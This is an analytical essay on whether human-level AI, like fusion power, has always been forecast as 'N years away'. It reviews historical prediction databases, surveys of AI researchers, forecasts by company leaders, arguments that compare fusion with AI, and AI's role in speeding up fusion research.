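Many people have predicted a year for human-level AI without extrapolating from any measured trend. Their forecasts go back to the 1950s, so the record is now long enough to check whether human-level AI, like fusion power, has been "always N years away" and, if so, what N is.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 AI predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for an AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a group.

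Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular sayings about AI forecasts against the data. According to the first, the Maes-Garreau law, people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22 percent) gave a date within five years of the expected death. The second saying is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too late for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. This saying fit the data better, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36 percent) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had put AI a similar number of years away.

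A third of the forecasts fall in a ten-year band, which is a cluster but too weak to treat as a rule. The early record also leaves out the pessimists. Armstrong's post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions*, explains that many people in the early days of computing thought AI was impossible, so they gave no date to plot. Before the 1990s, nobody in the database named a date more than fifty years ahead. One reader added that people are more likely to talk about AI timelines in public if they think the wait is short.

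### A misread spreadsheet column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, so expertise seemed to add nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake, and both men agreed with her. Their public spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, but not who was an expert. One of the eight possible answers was "expert authority", which meant roughly that the date rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. Sixty-two predictions had that label, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper, which suggests that the label was mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

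An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and an outsider who relied on experts could count as an expert. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by what the forecasters did:

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
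| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The band is wider here than in the original paper, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Still, AGI researchers named dates in this band twice as often as other AI researchers did. Differences in knowledge may explain part of this gap, but part is surely self-selection, because people who think AGI is near have more reason to make it their career. The saying about 15 to 25 years describes enthusiasts fairly well but the rest of the field much less well.

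### The 1972 poll

The largest group of early forecasters hardly affected these results. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence the following year. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers "20 years", "50 years" and "more than 50 years" for machines as intelligent as people drew roughly equal numbers. The median answer was 50 years, which implied a date of 2022.

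Armstrong and Sotala treated the whole poll as one data point. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in their database, so anyone who judges early AI researchers by their public statements ignores most of those whose views we know. She also notes that the poll's median wait of 50 years was longer than in almost all later surveys up to 2015, which mostly gave 30 to 40. The poll seems to have offered only about five answers, so some people who would have said 35 may have rounded up to 50.

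The poll was taken 54 years ago. Respondents who chose 20 years were wrong. Those who chose 50 were a few years too early if AGI means a machine that can do every human task, but about right by some looser definitions. Those who chose more than 50 may still be right.

### Platt's law

Yudkowsky gives a different number in his 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He credits Charles Platt with the rule that "any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years out" (strong AI is an older name for AGI). This is the fusion joke with N fixed at 30, and it implies a slope of 0 because the predicted wait is the same whatever year the forecast is made.

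Yudkowsky uses Platt's law, which says that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away, against Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. In his dialogue, the character who speaks for him correctly guesses that the report puts AGI about 30 years away; its median is 2050. Yudkowsky suspects that a model with enough adjustable assumptions will produce whatever wait sounds reasonable. The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy replies that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. If so, the predicted wait shrinks by a year each year, and the 30 years are a coincidence. Yudkowsky doubts such tests because the people who run them already know how things turned out.

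Cotra's 2050 forecast can't confirm Platt's law by itself, because a single forecast can't show whether the predicted wait stays the same over time. By 2022 her median was about 2040, a wait of 18 years, which contradicts the law. Yudkowsky's other examples are mixed. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", which fits exactly. But in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec named 2010, a wait of 22 years, and in 1999 Yudkowsky himself, then a teenager, named 2020, a wait of 21. Both waits are closer to Armstrong and Sotala's cluster than to Platt's 30 years.

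### Surveys of AI researchers

Survey organisers choose whom to ask, so the results depend less on who likes to make predictions in public, but they still depend on who is chosen. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, roughly 33 years after the survey. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of their 170 respondents came from a list of leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI.

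The definition of the milestone matters at least as much. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid for. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do 90 percent of these tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent thus doubled the forecast wait, much as the wait for fusion is longer if the milestone is a commercial plant rather than a demonstration plant.

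To measure a slope, we need the same question asked at least twice. A few cases come close:

| Who answered | First median | Second median | Slope of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same small panel of AI researchers, 2016 and 2019 | 2062 (46 years) | 2076 (57 years) | +3.7 |
| Separate samples of AI researchers, 2019 and 2022 | 2060 (41 years) | 2060 (38 years) | −1 |
| Large surveys of AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | 2060 (38 years) | 2047 (24 years) | −14 |
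| Cotra alone, 2020 and 2022 | 2050 (30 years) | 2040 (18 years) | −6 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the panel's answers, and the shift was not statistically significant. Researchers the team first contacted in 2019 had much the same views as the larger group surveyed in 2016. The implied date therefore seems to have stayed near 2060 for about six years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of beating people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The expected wait fell by 14 years in one year, a slope of −14. This can't describe a steady pace, because the wait would have reached zero in less than two years, and it shows that researchers had changed their minds about the whole problem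 at once.

The combined forecast also gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, so its earliest date is close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field and that different wordings produce substantially different dates. Neither problem explains the jump well unless that problem changed between 2022 and 2023.

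### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

A survey's median can also move because different people replied. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) avoids this by following thirteen named people, along with Metaculus and the company's own forecast. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* moved theirs later, while only one person moved a date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier.

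A forecast date can move later without the expected wait getting longer, because time has passed between forecasts. The definitions also differ, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), the LessWrong version of the tracker, is by its own description "pretty generous" about which ones it treats as equivalent. The reversals are mildly encouraging. If forecasters can predict which way they will next revise a forecast, they should revise it now, so those whose dates slipped every year should have noticed the pattern and corrected for it. These forecasters have changed direction twice in about three years, apparently in response to news.

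Kokotajlo and Lifland also check their scenario against events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they and a colleague estimate that AI has progressed at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent, the wait remaining on the scenario's calendar shrinks by nine months for each year that passes, a slope of −0.75. They now expect slightly earlier dates than they did in the spring. They have also made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, which only some of them had assumed before. If governments do intervene, a missed date can be defended in the same way as the 1976 fusion plan, on the grounds that the condition was not met.

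The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

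These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century. With that chance included, the median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, since 80 percent of 62.5 is 50. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. That is a little over 30 years away, as Platt would have predicted.

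The panel hadn't answered this question before, so its forecasts can't yet be compared over time. Nine months earlier, it had answered a related question about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases are small and in the same direction as the revisions FutureSearch recorded.

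Other groups expect change much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an AI Digest survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. About a year earlier, AI researchers had given 2047 for almost the same event. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so many probably already thought AGI was near.

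Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found a similar divide in October. They report that 91 percent of staff at Anthropic, where they did the research, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of US adults. More than half the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then. Anthropic's staff know the technology better than most people and have a stake in its success, like the fusion companies that name early dates. Unlike most AGI forecasts, these forecasts can be checked within about four years.

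### Misses in both directions

Early AI researchers sometimes promised far too much. A review of past forecasts by Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes Moravec's account that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of "building a fully intelligent machine in a decade". Moravec's own forecast for 2010 also failed, although he was right about the trend in computing power. He expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations a second by about then, and they did so in 2008. He had also estimated that matching the human brain would take about that much computing power, but it was not enough to produce human-level AI.

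Narrower forecasts have also been too early. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none in 2020. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but most cars still need a driver.

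Forecasts of AI test results have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two tests of general knowledge and reading. In spring 2026 the institute's panel expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a task length of 3 hours 6 minutes at that success rate.

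Research problems are harder to forecast than test scores. Armstrong and Sotala argued that people can schedule work fairly well if it takes only effort and money, but seldom know when a new insight will come. They noted that mathematicians rarely try to predict when a major problem will be solved.

AI experts who made forecasts disagreed widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these famous mathematical problems. The median answer was 60 percent, but a quarter of the experts gave 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

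It would be neat if forecasters were always too early about jobs and too late about tests, but the one-year forecasts that Epoch AI checked do not fit that pattern:

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
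| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Survey respondents overestimated results on one test and underestimated them on another, and their forecast of revenue, the most practical of the five measures, was off by almost half. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Knowing who forecast the next year's scores well therefore doesn't help much in deciding whose date for AGI to trust.

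### Compared with fusion's record

The fusion forecasts that have failed were nearly all too early, whereas AI forecasts have failed in both directions. Part of this difference arises because a forecast for a fusion plant can't prove too late until a plant exists, but proves too early as soon as its date passes without one. The same is true of AGI forecasts among people who think AGI has not arrived. The AI forecasts that proved too late were for narrower milestones that have already been reached, so they should be compared with fusion milestones that physicists have reached. Those mostly came later than forecast. The National Ignition Facility achieved ignition twelve or thirteen years after one of its physicists expected it, and no tokamak has reached the gain of 1 that the designers of the Princeton machine wanted in the 1980s.

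Around 1970, the fusion researchers Rose and Post expected useful power in roughly 20 to 30 years, while the median computer scientist in Michie's poll expected human-level AI in 50. Computer scientists as a group were more cautious than the fusion researchers, although the public statements that people remember suggest otherwise.

Fusion forecasts once jumped as AI forecasts did in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Rose's 1968 forecast had a midpoint of 30 years, and Post's 1971 forecast had one of 19, after the Soviet tokamak result had changed what physicists thought possible. Treating the two men as one forecaster gives a slope of −3.7. The Soviet measurement was correct, and plasma confinement improved enormously over the next 25 years, but the date was still wrong by decades. A survey of thousands of researchers is better evidence than two men's forecasts, but those researchers also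 moved their date after a single striking advance, and even a real advance may not show how much work is left.

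## Arguments that compare fusion with AI

People also argue directly from fusion to AI, without surveys or measured trends. These arguments are usually only a sentence long, so it is hard to tell what would count against the argument. A forum post from 2021 states its premises, so it is a good place to start.

### Known physics, a blueprint and tens of billions of dollars

Logan Zoellner posted *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* on the forum LessWrong on November 11, 2021. It drew eight comments and a score of zero, according to GreaterWrong (2021), a site that mirrors the forum. Zoellner describes two technologies and asks which we should expect first:

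1. Scientists fully understand the physical laws behind technology A. Nobody agrees on the rules behind technology B, or on whether it will work.
2. Technology A has a blueprint that scientists universally expect to work. Most experts think the existing blueprints for B will fail, however far anyone scales them up.
3. A worldwide consortium is building A with tens of billions of dollars. The largest projects for B cost tens of millions, and people often call even that too expensive.

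Technology A is fusion and B is AGI. Zoellner concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away.

This argument needs a fourth premise, that technologies with known laws, an agreed design and plenty of money tend to arrive before technologies without them. One commenter's counterexample was Hitler's plan to connect European cities by trains running on rails three metres apart, about twice the standard width. The railway would have needed no dramatic new technology, but nobody built it, whereas people have since landed on the Moon and bought smartphones. One example doesn't refute a tendency, and the commenter chose this one because it failed, but Zoellner gives no examples that support the tendency either.

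Another commenter noted that the known laws of physics also show that fusion is hard, since they rule out many approaches. Zoellner argues that AGI must be further off than fusion. We understand in detail what a fusion reactor takes and it is still at least 15 years away, he reasons, whereas we don't understand AGI. That doesn't follow, because not knowing how hard a problem is should make us give more probability to early dates as well as very late ones. The range of plausible dates for AGI is therefore wide, and fusion's date could fall anywhere inside it.

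Commenters also disputed the evidence. One wrote that experts keep underestimating how long fusion will take and overestimating how long AI will take. Zoellner replied that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. The record partly supports both views, because forecasters have often been too cautious about AI test results and too optimistic about human-level AI. Another said that fusion's budget shows only that it did better in politics, and that politicians' opinions are little evidence about the technology.

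One reply compares AGI to a bomb instead of a reactor. Physicists achieved uncontrolled fusion in the 1950s with the hydrogen bomb, and the hard part since then has been keeping the reaction within a narrow balance. The commenter suggests that AGI needs no such balance and would sustain itself once somebody achieved it. The commenter also argues the other side, noting that stars have been fusing atoms for over 13 billion years without help, while nobody has observed intelligence beyond this planet. Neither point helps predict when AGI will arrive. The bomb comparison also depends on what we want from AGI. An AI that matches people only some of the time may need no fine balance, but one that a company can leave unsupervised is more like a reactor, because it has to be reliable.

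### The premises in December 2026

The premise about money has held up worst. In 2021 a commenter had already objected that ITER's construction cost should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips over a similar period, not with the cost of training one model. By 2026 the AI figure is larger on either comparison. Anthropic's share offering in November raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. All the private fusion companies together say they still need slightly less than that, $77 billion, to reach the market. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), which has raised more than most of them, puts its total at $4 billion. Anthropic has recently been spending close to $40 billion a year on computing, and at that rate it would spend the equivalent of ITER's official cost of $22 billion in less than seven months.

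The objection about politics also applies to AI, since investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic is no better as evidence about AGI than governments' support for ITER was as evidence about fusion. But money also pays for experiments, and in that respect AI's position has changed since Zoellner wrote.

The premise about known laws is true only at the most basic level. Physicists know the equations, but Griffin, Wallace and Brown write in the Google DeepMind essay *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (2026) that much of plasma physics remains poorly understood. Detailed simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, and when a simulation and an experiment disagree, scientists often can't tell which is wrong. Tammy Ma of Livermore rejects the idea that only engineering remains, noting that the National Ignition Facility does not get ignition on every shot. For AGI, Zoellner was right that there is no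 equivalent of E = mc². *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) made a similar point a year earlier, judging basic research on AGI much less mature than nuclear physics was just before the Manhattan Project. AI companies can now predict some measurements of their models quite well, but they still have no theory for determining what level would be enough for AGI.

On the blueprint, Zoellner guessed that about 99 percent of people who have studied fusion think a tokamak with a scientific gain above 1 is possible with current technology. Commonwealth Fusion's chief scientist, Brandon Sorbom, makes a similar claim in Shankland's article, saying that plasma physicists who reviewed SPARC doubted only whether the company could build the magnets. The company has since tested 13 of the large magnets and found them nearly identical. Sorbom's claim is plausible, though he has an interest in making it. But it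 is about gain, whereas Zoellner's conclusion is about commercial fusion, and nobody has a tested blueprint for a commercial plant.

Experts still disagree about how to build AGI. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems that scaling supposedly can't solve, including continual learning, data efficiency and reliability, and says that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong, at least for reliability. The length of software task that the best models finish 80 percent of the time rose from 25 minutes in August 2025 to about three hours in spring 2026. Developers achieved this partly by adding reinforcement learning to the 2021 recipe, so Zoellner's experts may have been right that scaling alone would not be enough, though they would have been wrong to infer that the missing pieces were far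 off.

The premise about money therefore now favours AI, and the other two support fusion less than Zoellner thought. This removes Zoellner's reason for expecting AGI after fusion power. It doesn't show that AGI will come first, because the tendency Zoellner relied on is just as doubtful when it favours AI.

### "Perpetually 5 to 10 years away"

Most people who compare fusion with AI have broken promises in mind. Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to stay five to ten years away, as fusion has. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) applies to AGI the joke that fusion is always 20 years away. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (February 2025) doesn't mention fusion, but it suggests how such a pattern could arise. It suggests that a promise of AGI in a few years is near enough to excite people and distant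 enough that most will have forgotten it by the time it is made again.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that predicted dates for AGI often move with funding cycles and competition. Companies can present AGI as imminent when they want investment and light regulation, and as distant and uncertain at other times. AGI also has no agreed definition, as Chambers notes, so nobody can hold a forecaster to a missed date. This argument is much better than the joke, and if it is right, the leaders' dates are no evidence of when AGI will arrive.

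But the argument needs a record of dates that came and went. These are some of the forecasts that Axios and *Deep Hype* collect:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | 50 percent chance of AGI | 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2035 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI that gradually becomes better than people at almost everything, over two or three years | 2027 or early 2028 |
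| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AGI during President Trump's term | Before late January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | June 2025 | AGI "will begin to happen" | 2030 |

None of these dates has passed. Earlier promises of human-level AI did not come true, but today's company leaders don't yet have a record of missed dates like fusion's. The stated wait has also varied. Legg's was 17 years, and Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with him, named a date five years away. If we treat them as one forecaster, the slope is about −0.9, and the implied date moved by only two years in fourteen. Until 2022, surveys of AI researchers gave waits of about 40 years. Even according to the magazine passage Chambers quotes in support, timelines have become shorter as AI has improved.

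A sceptic could accept all this and still expect the predicted wait for AI to stay at its current length. Fusion forecasts also shortened after the Soviet tokamak result, then lengthened again. We could begin to test this prediction in the early 2030s by checking whether the same people are still naming dates five to ten years ahead.

The usual reply to sceptics is that AI, unlike fusion, keeps producing results. In February 2025, Axios complained that AI systems still failed to count letters in words. Over the next year, the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks rose from about 50 minutes to about 12 hours. This is a good answer to the claim that AI makes no progress, but a weaker one to the claim that AGI will keep receding, because a field can improve for a long time and still fall short if its goal is far enough away. Griffin and colleagues describe about 70 years of fairly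 steady progress in fusion experiments, and think that in most fields as much progress would have solved the main problems decades ago.

### Altman's fusion dates and his AGI dates

Sam Altman has made forecasts about both fusion and AI, so his record on one might be used to judge his forecasts about the other. Becker (2025), in the Fortune article *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*, reports that Altman said in January 2025 that "fusion's gonna work" within a few years. He was referring to Helion, where he chaired the board and had invested over $375 million. Becker recalls that in 2022 Altman expected that by 2024 Helion would have answered every question needed to design a mass-producible generator, which didn't happen. Becker uses this missed forecast to cast doubt on Altman's newer claim about fusion, but not on his forecasts about AGI. Extending the doubt to AGI would require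 assuming that whatever caused Altman's errors about fusion also affects his judgment about AI.

Optimism could be one such trait, and a financial interest in early dates is another. Suppose we think Altman is equally likely to be a careful forecaster or someone who names early dates whatever the evidence. A careful forecaster might miss a deadline like Helion's 40 percent of the time, and someone who always names early dates might miss it 90 percent of the time. After one miss, the chance that Altman always names early dates rises from 50 to 69 percent. We should then give his AGI forecast less weight, but the miss isn't a reason to expect AGI later than we would have if he had made no forecast.

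There is also a reason to judge Altman's fusion and AI forecasts separately. His 2024 date for fusion matched Helion's own target, so he may simply have believed the engineers, whereas at OpenAI he sees unreleased models and can compare them with earlier forecasts. But Helion had published so little that nobody outside the company could check its claims, and the same is partly true of an AI company's unreleased work. When Becker asked Helion's chief executive why the 2028 date was more trustworthy than the old one, the executive answered that the company was doing something incredibly complex that nobody had done before. Becker reasonably took this as a further reason for doubt.

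We will have better evidence soon. Helion's agreement with Microsoft is for 2028, and Altman reportedly promised AGI within the presidential term that ends in January 2029. The fusion forecast will be much easier to check than the AGI one.

### Differences that could matter

Whether fusion's delays are a guide to AI depends on what caused them and whether AI has the same problem.

Fusion experiments are slow and scarce. Most researchers depend on about ten leading facilities worldwide, according to Griffin and colleagues, and well-validated data may amount to only a few hundred or a few thousand shots. Because each experiment costs so much, scientists prefer ones that are unlikely to fail, and as a result much of their data covers similar conditions. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that a machine takes 10 to 15 years from starting up to get close to its peak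 performance. The Princeton tokamak took 12 years from first plasma to its power record, and the National Ignition Facility took 12 or 13 from opening to ignition, both within Loarte's range. If SPARC starts in 2027 and follows the same pattern, it will get close to its peak between 2037 and 2042, well after Commonwealth Fusion wants its first power plant on the grid.

The company answers that SPARC doesn't need to reach its peak performance. It is designed for a gain above 10, so a much poorer result would still exceed 1. According to Shankland, operators could reach that level either with the magnets at full strength and a relatively calm plasma, or with weaker magnets and a hotter plasma edge. That makes an early gain above 1 more likely, but a power plant needs more than that. SPARC can run for only about 30 seconds at a time before heat threatens its magnets, and Loarte warns that a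 plasma that works under those conditions may not scale to a reactor.

AI researchers can test many ideas on small models within days and release new large ones several times a year. This is probably the most important difference from fusion, since quick trials reveal a mistaken theory before anyone has spent a decade on it. The difference could shrink, though, because the largest training runs are becoming much more expensive. If results from small models also stop predicting how large ones behave, AI researchers will have to test more of their ideas at full scale, which is closer to the situation in fusion.

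AI also earns money before it reaches its final goal, whereas fusion's main product comes only "at the end of the line", as Griffin and colleagues put it. This helps explain why governments could cut fusion funding in the 1980s and 1990s without anybody losing a service they used. Revenue keeps AI research going through a disappointing year, but it doesn't show that the research is heading for AGI, because a company could earn a great deal from software that never becomes AGI.

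The goal is also clearer for fusion than for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a combined forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second event also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap. The wording seems to have changed the answers more than any news about AI did. A vague goal makes it easier for companies to announce AGI early and for sceptics to keep denying it, so some people could still say AGI is "always N years away" whatever machines can do.

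Fusion has a materials problem with no close counterpart in AI. Most of the energy from deuterium–tritium fuel leaves as fast neutrons, and a plant must catch them in a blanket, a thick layer around the plasma that turns their energy into heat and breeds tritium. Nobody has built a full-scale blanket. Agnello, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy*, explain that each neutron carries 14 million electronvolts, while most existing data on nuclear materials come from neutrons with less than 2 million. In a power plant, fusion neutrons could knock every atom in a component out of place tens of times a year. This bombardment can make steel swell and turn brittle, and few facilities can reproduce it for testing. Engineers can't yet say exactly how much damage a material must survive, because that depends on the plant's design, which in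 turn depends on the materials.

AI needs physical infrastructure too. Agnello and colleagues cite an estimate that it may use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about as much as Japan uses now. But companies already know how to make chips and build power stations, so a shortage of either would slow AI down without raising doubts about whether they can be built.

Regulation is the hardest difference to assess, because we can learn little from either record about how regulators would treat a technology that is about to arrive. Altman has called for governments to permit fusion reactors quickly, but permits didn't cause the missed fusion dates so far, because no plant has been close enough to completion for a permit to delay it. For AI, the European Union requires closer scrutiny of the most capable models, while the United States has moved towards lighter rules. That could change,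 and some AI forecasters now make their dates conditional on governments not intervening.

### If AI speeds up fusion

All these comparisons treat fusion and AI as separate technologies, but they are becoming less separate. In October 2025, Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* announced work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) on three tasks. The first is simulating the plasma with TORAX, a fast open-source program that lets CFS test operating plans before its SPARC machine runs. The second is searching those simulations for the settings that should produce the most fusion power within the machine's limits. The third is real-time control, in which a program learns by trial and error to move the plasma's exhaust heat around so that it doesn't damage one spot on the wall. CFS's *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* compares this to DeepMind's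 earlier work on video games, since the AI would be given a goal, such as maximum fusion power, and learn to adjust the controls.

DeepMind and Swiss researchers had already used this kind of learning to control the magnets of a real tokamak. The results for SPARC all come from simulation because the machine isn't finished. When the partnership began, the company expected to turn SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), but that date has since slipped. Better simulations can save time once a machine is running, but the machine still has to be built.

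A larger project followed in October 2026. *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) describes a "digital twin" of SPARC, a computer model that would update itself after every pulse. Commonwealth Fusion is building it with four US national laboratories and companies including NVIDIA and DeepMind. The partners aim to forecast a whole pulse in under 20 minutes, fast enough to help physicists choose the settings for the next one. They will first test the methods on a tokamak that is already running.

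The two 2026 reviews agree that AI helps most in conditions like those in its training data. Researchers can run a slow simulation many times and train a model called a surrogate to imitate the results. Agnello and colleagues report one type that is about a million times faster than the usual solvers. But a surrogate is reliable only for conditions like those it learned from, and by the time researchers have enough data to train one, they have often found the answer they wanted by ordinary means. Griffin and colleagues, who interviewed 25 experts, found a similar limit in predicting disruptions, the sudden losses of control that can damage a tokamak. AI models can identify past disruptions with high accuracy, but predicting new ones on a more powerful machine, early enough to stop them, is still an open problem, and SPARC and ITER will face it.

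The main obstacle in both reviews is a lack of usable data. JET left 40 years of measurements, but most are unprocessed and closed to commercial users, and releasing them may need the agreement of several European institutions. One expert called them a "stranded asset". Many of the measurements needed for materials don't exist. Microsoft researchers have used AI to cut a search for promising alloys from years to weeks, but researchers still have to expose the alloys to fusion neutrons. A neutron source for these tests is under construction in Granada, Spain, but for years it will be able to test only a limited number of samples, and AI can choose which to test first.

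Suppose a demonstration plant is 15 years away, with 5 years of design and analysis followed by 10 years of construction and testing. If AI made the design and analysis ten times faster, the wait would fall to 10.5 years, and even making them instantaneous would only reduce it to 10. To shorten the wait further, AI would have to speed up the physical work too, by finding designs that need fewer tests or by running robots that build and repair machines faster. Agnello and colleagues think that AI combined with automated laboratories might cut the time needed to develop and approve a new material to a few years, though nobody has yet done this for a fusion material.

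AI also affects fusion's funding. *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn* (Dina, 2026) attributes much of investors' interest in fusion to AI's demand for electricity. Google has invested in Commonwealth Fusion, and Microsoft has agreed to buy Helion's power. If investors lost faith in AI, fusion companies could lose funding too, even if nothing had gone wrong with their machines.

A forecast for fusion should depend partly on the forecaster's view of AI. Suppose a demonstration plant by 2045 is 80 percent likely if AGI arrives by 2035 and 40 percent likely if it doesn't. If the chance of AGI by 2035 is 50 percent, the overall chance of a plant is 60 percent. If the chance of AGI is 20 percent, the chance of a plant falls to 48 percent. Fusion would affect AI much less, because a fusion plant would only give AI companies another source of electricity. Somebody who expects AGI by 2030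 and the first fusion plant in 2060 has to explain why the plant would still take thirty years with machines as capable as people working on it. Neutron tests and construction would account for some of that time, but probably not all of it.

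## Choosing the class a technology belongs to

People who use fusion's missed dates to judge AI assume that the two belong to the same reference class. Perhaps they do, but each also belongs to many others. Both are long-promised inventions, but a fusion plant is also a large construction project and an energy technology, while AGI would be a piece of software. Kahneman's textbook committee could ask how other textbook committees had fared. Fusion and AI have no such obvious class, and the forecast depends heavily on which class we pick.

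### One case with many frequencies

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century, in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so he belongs to both classes. Both frequencies are correct, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

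It would help to know how English people with tuberculosis had fared, but we can't work it out from the two frequencies. Suppose each describes 1,000 people, and 50 are in both groups. Each frequency could be nine in ten whether all 50 did well or all 50 did badly. Smith needs new data, which may not exist.

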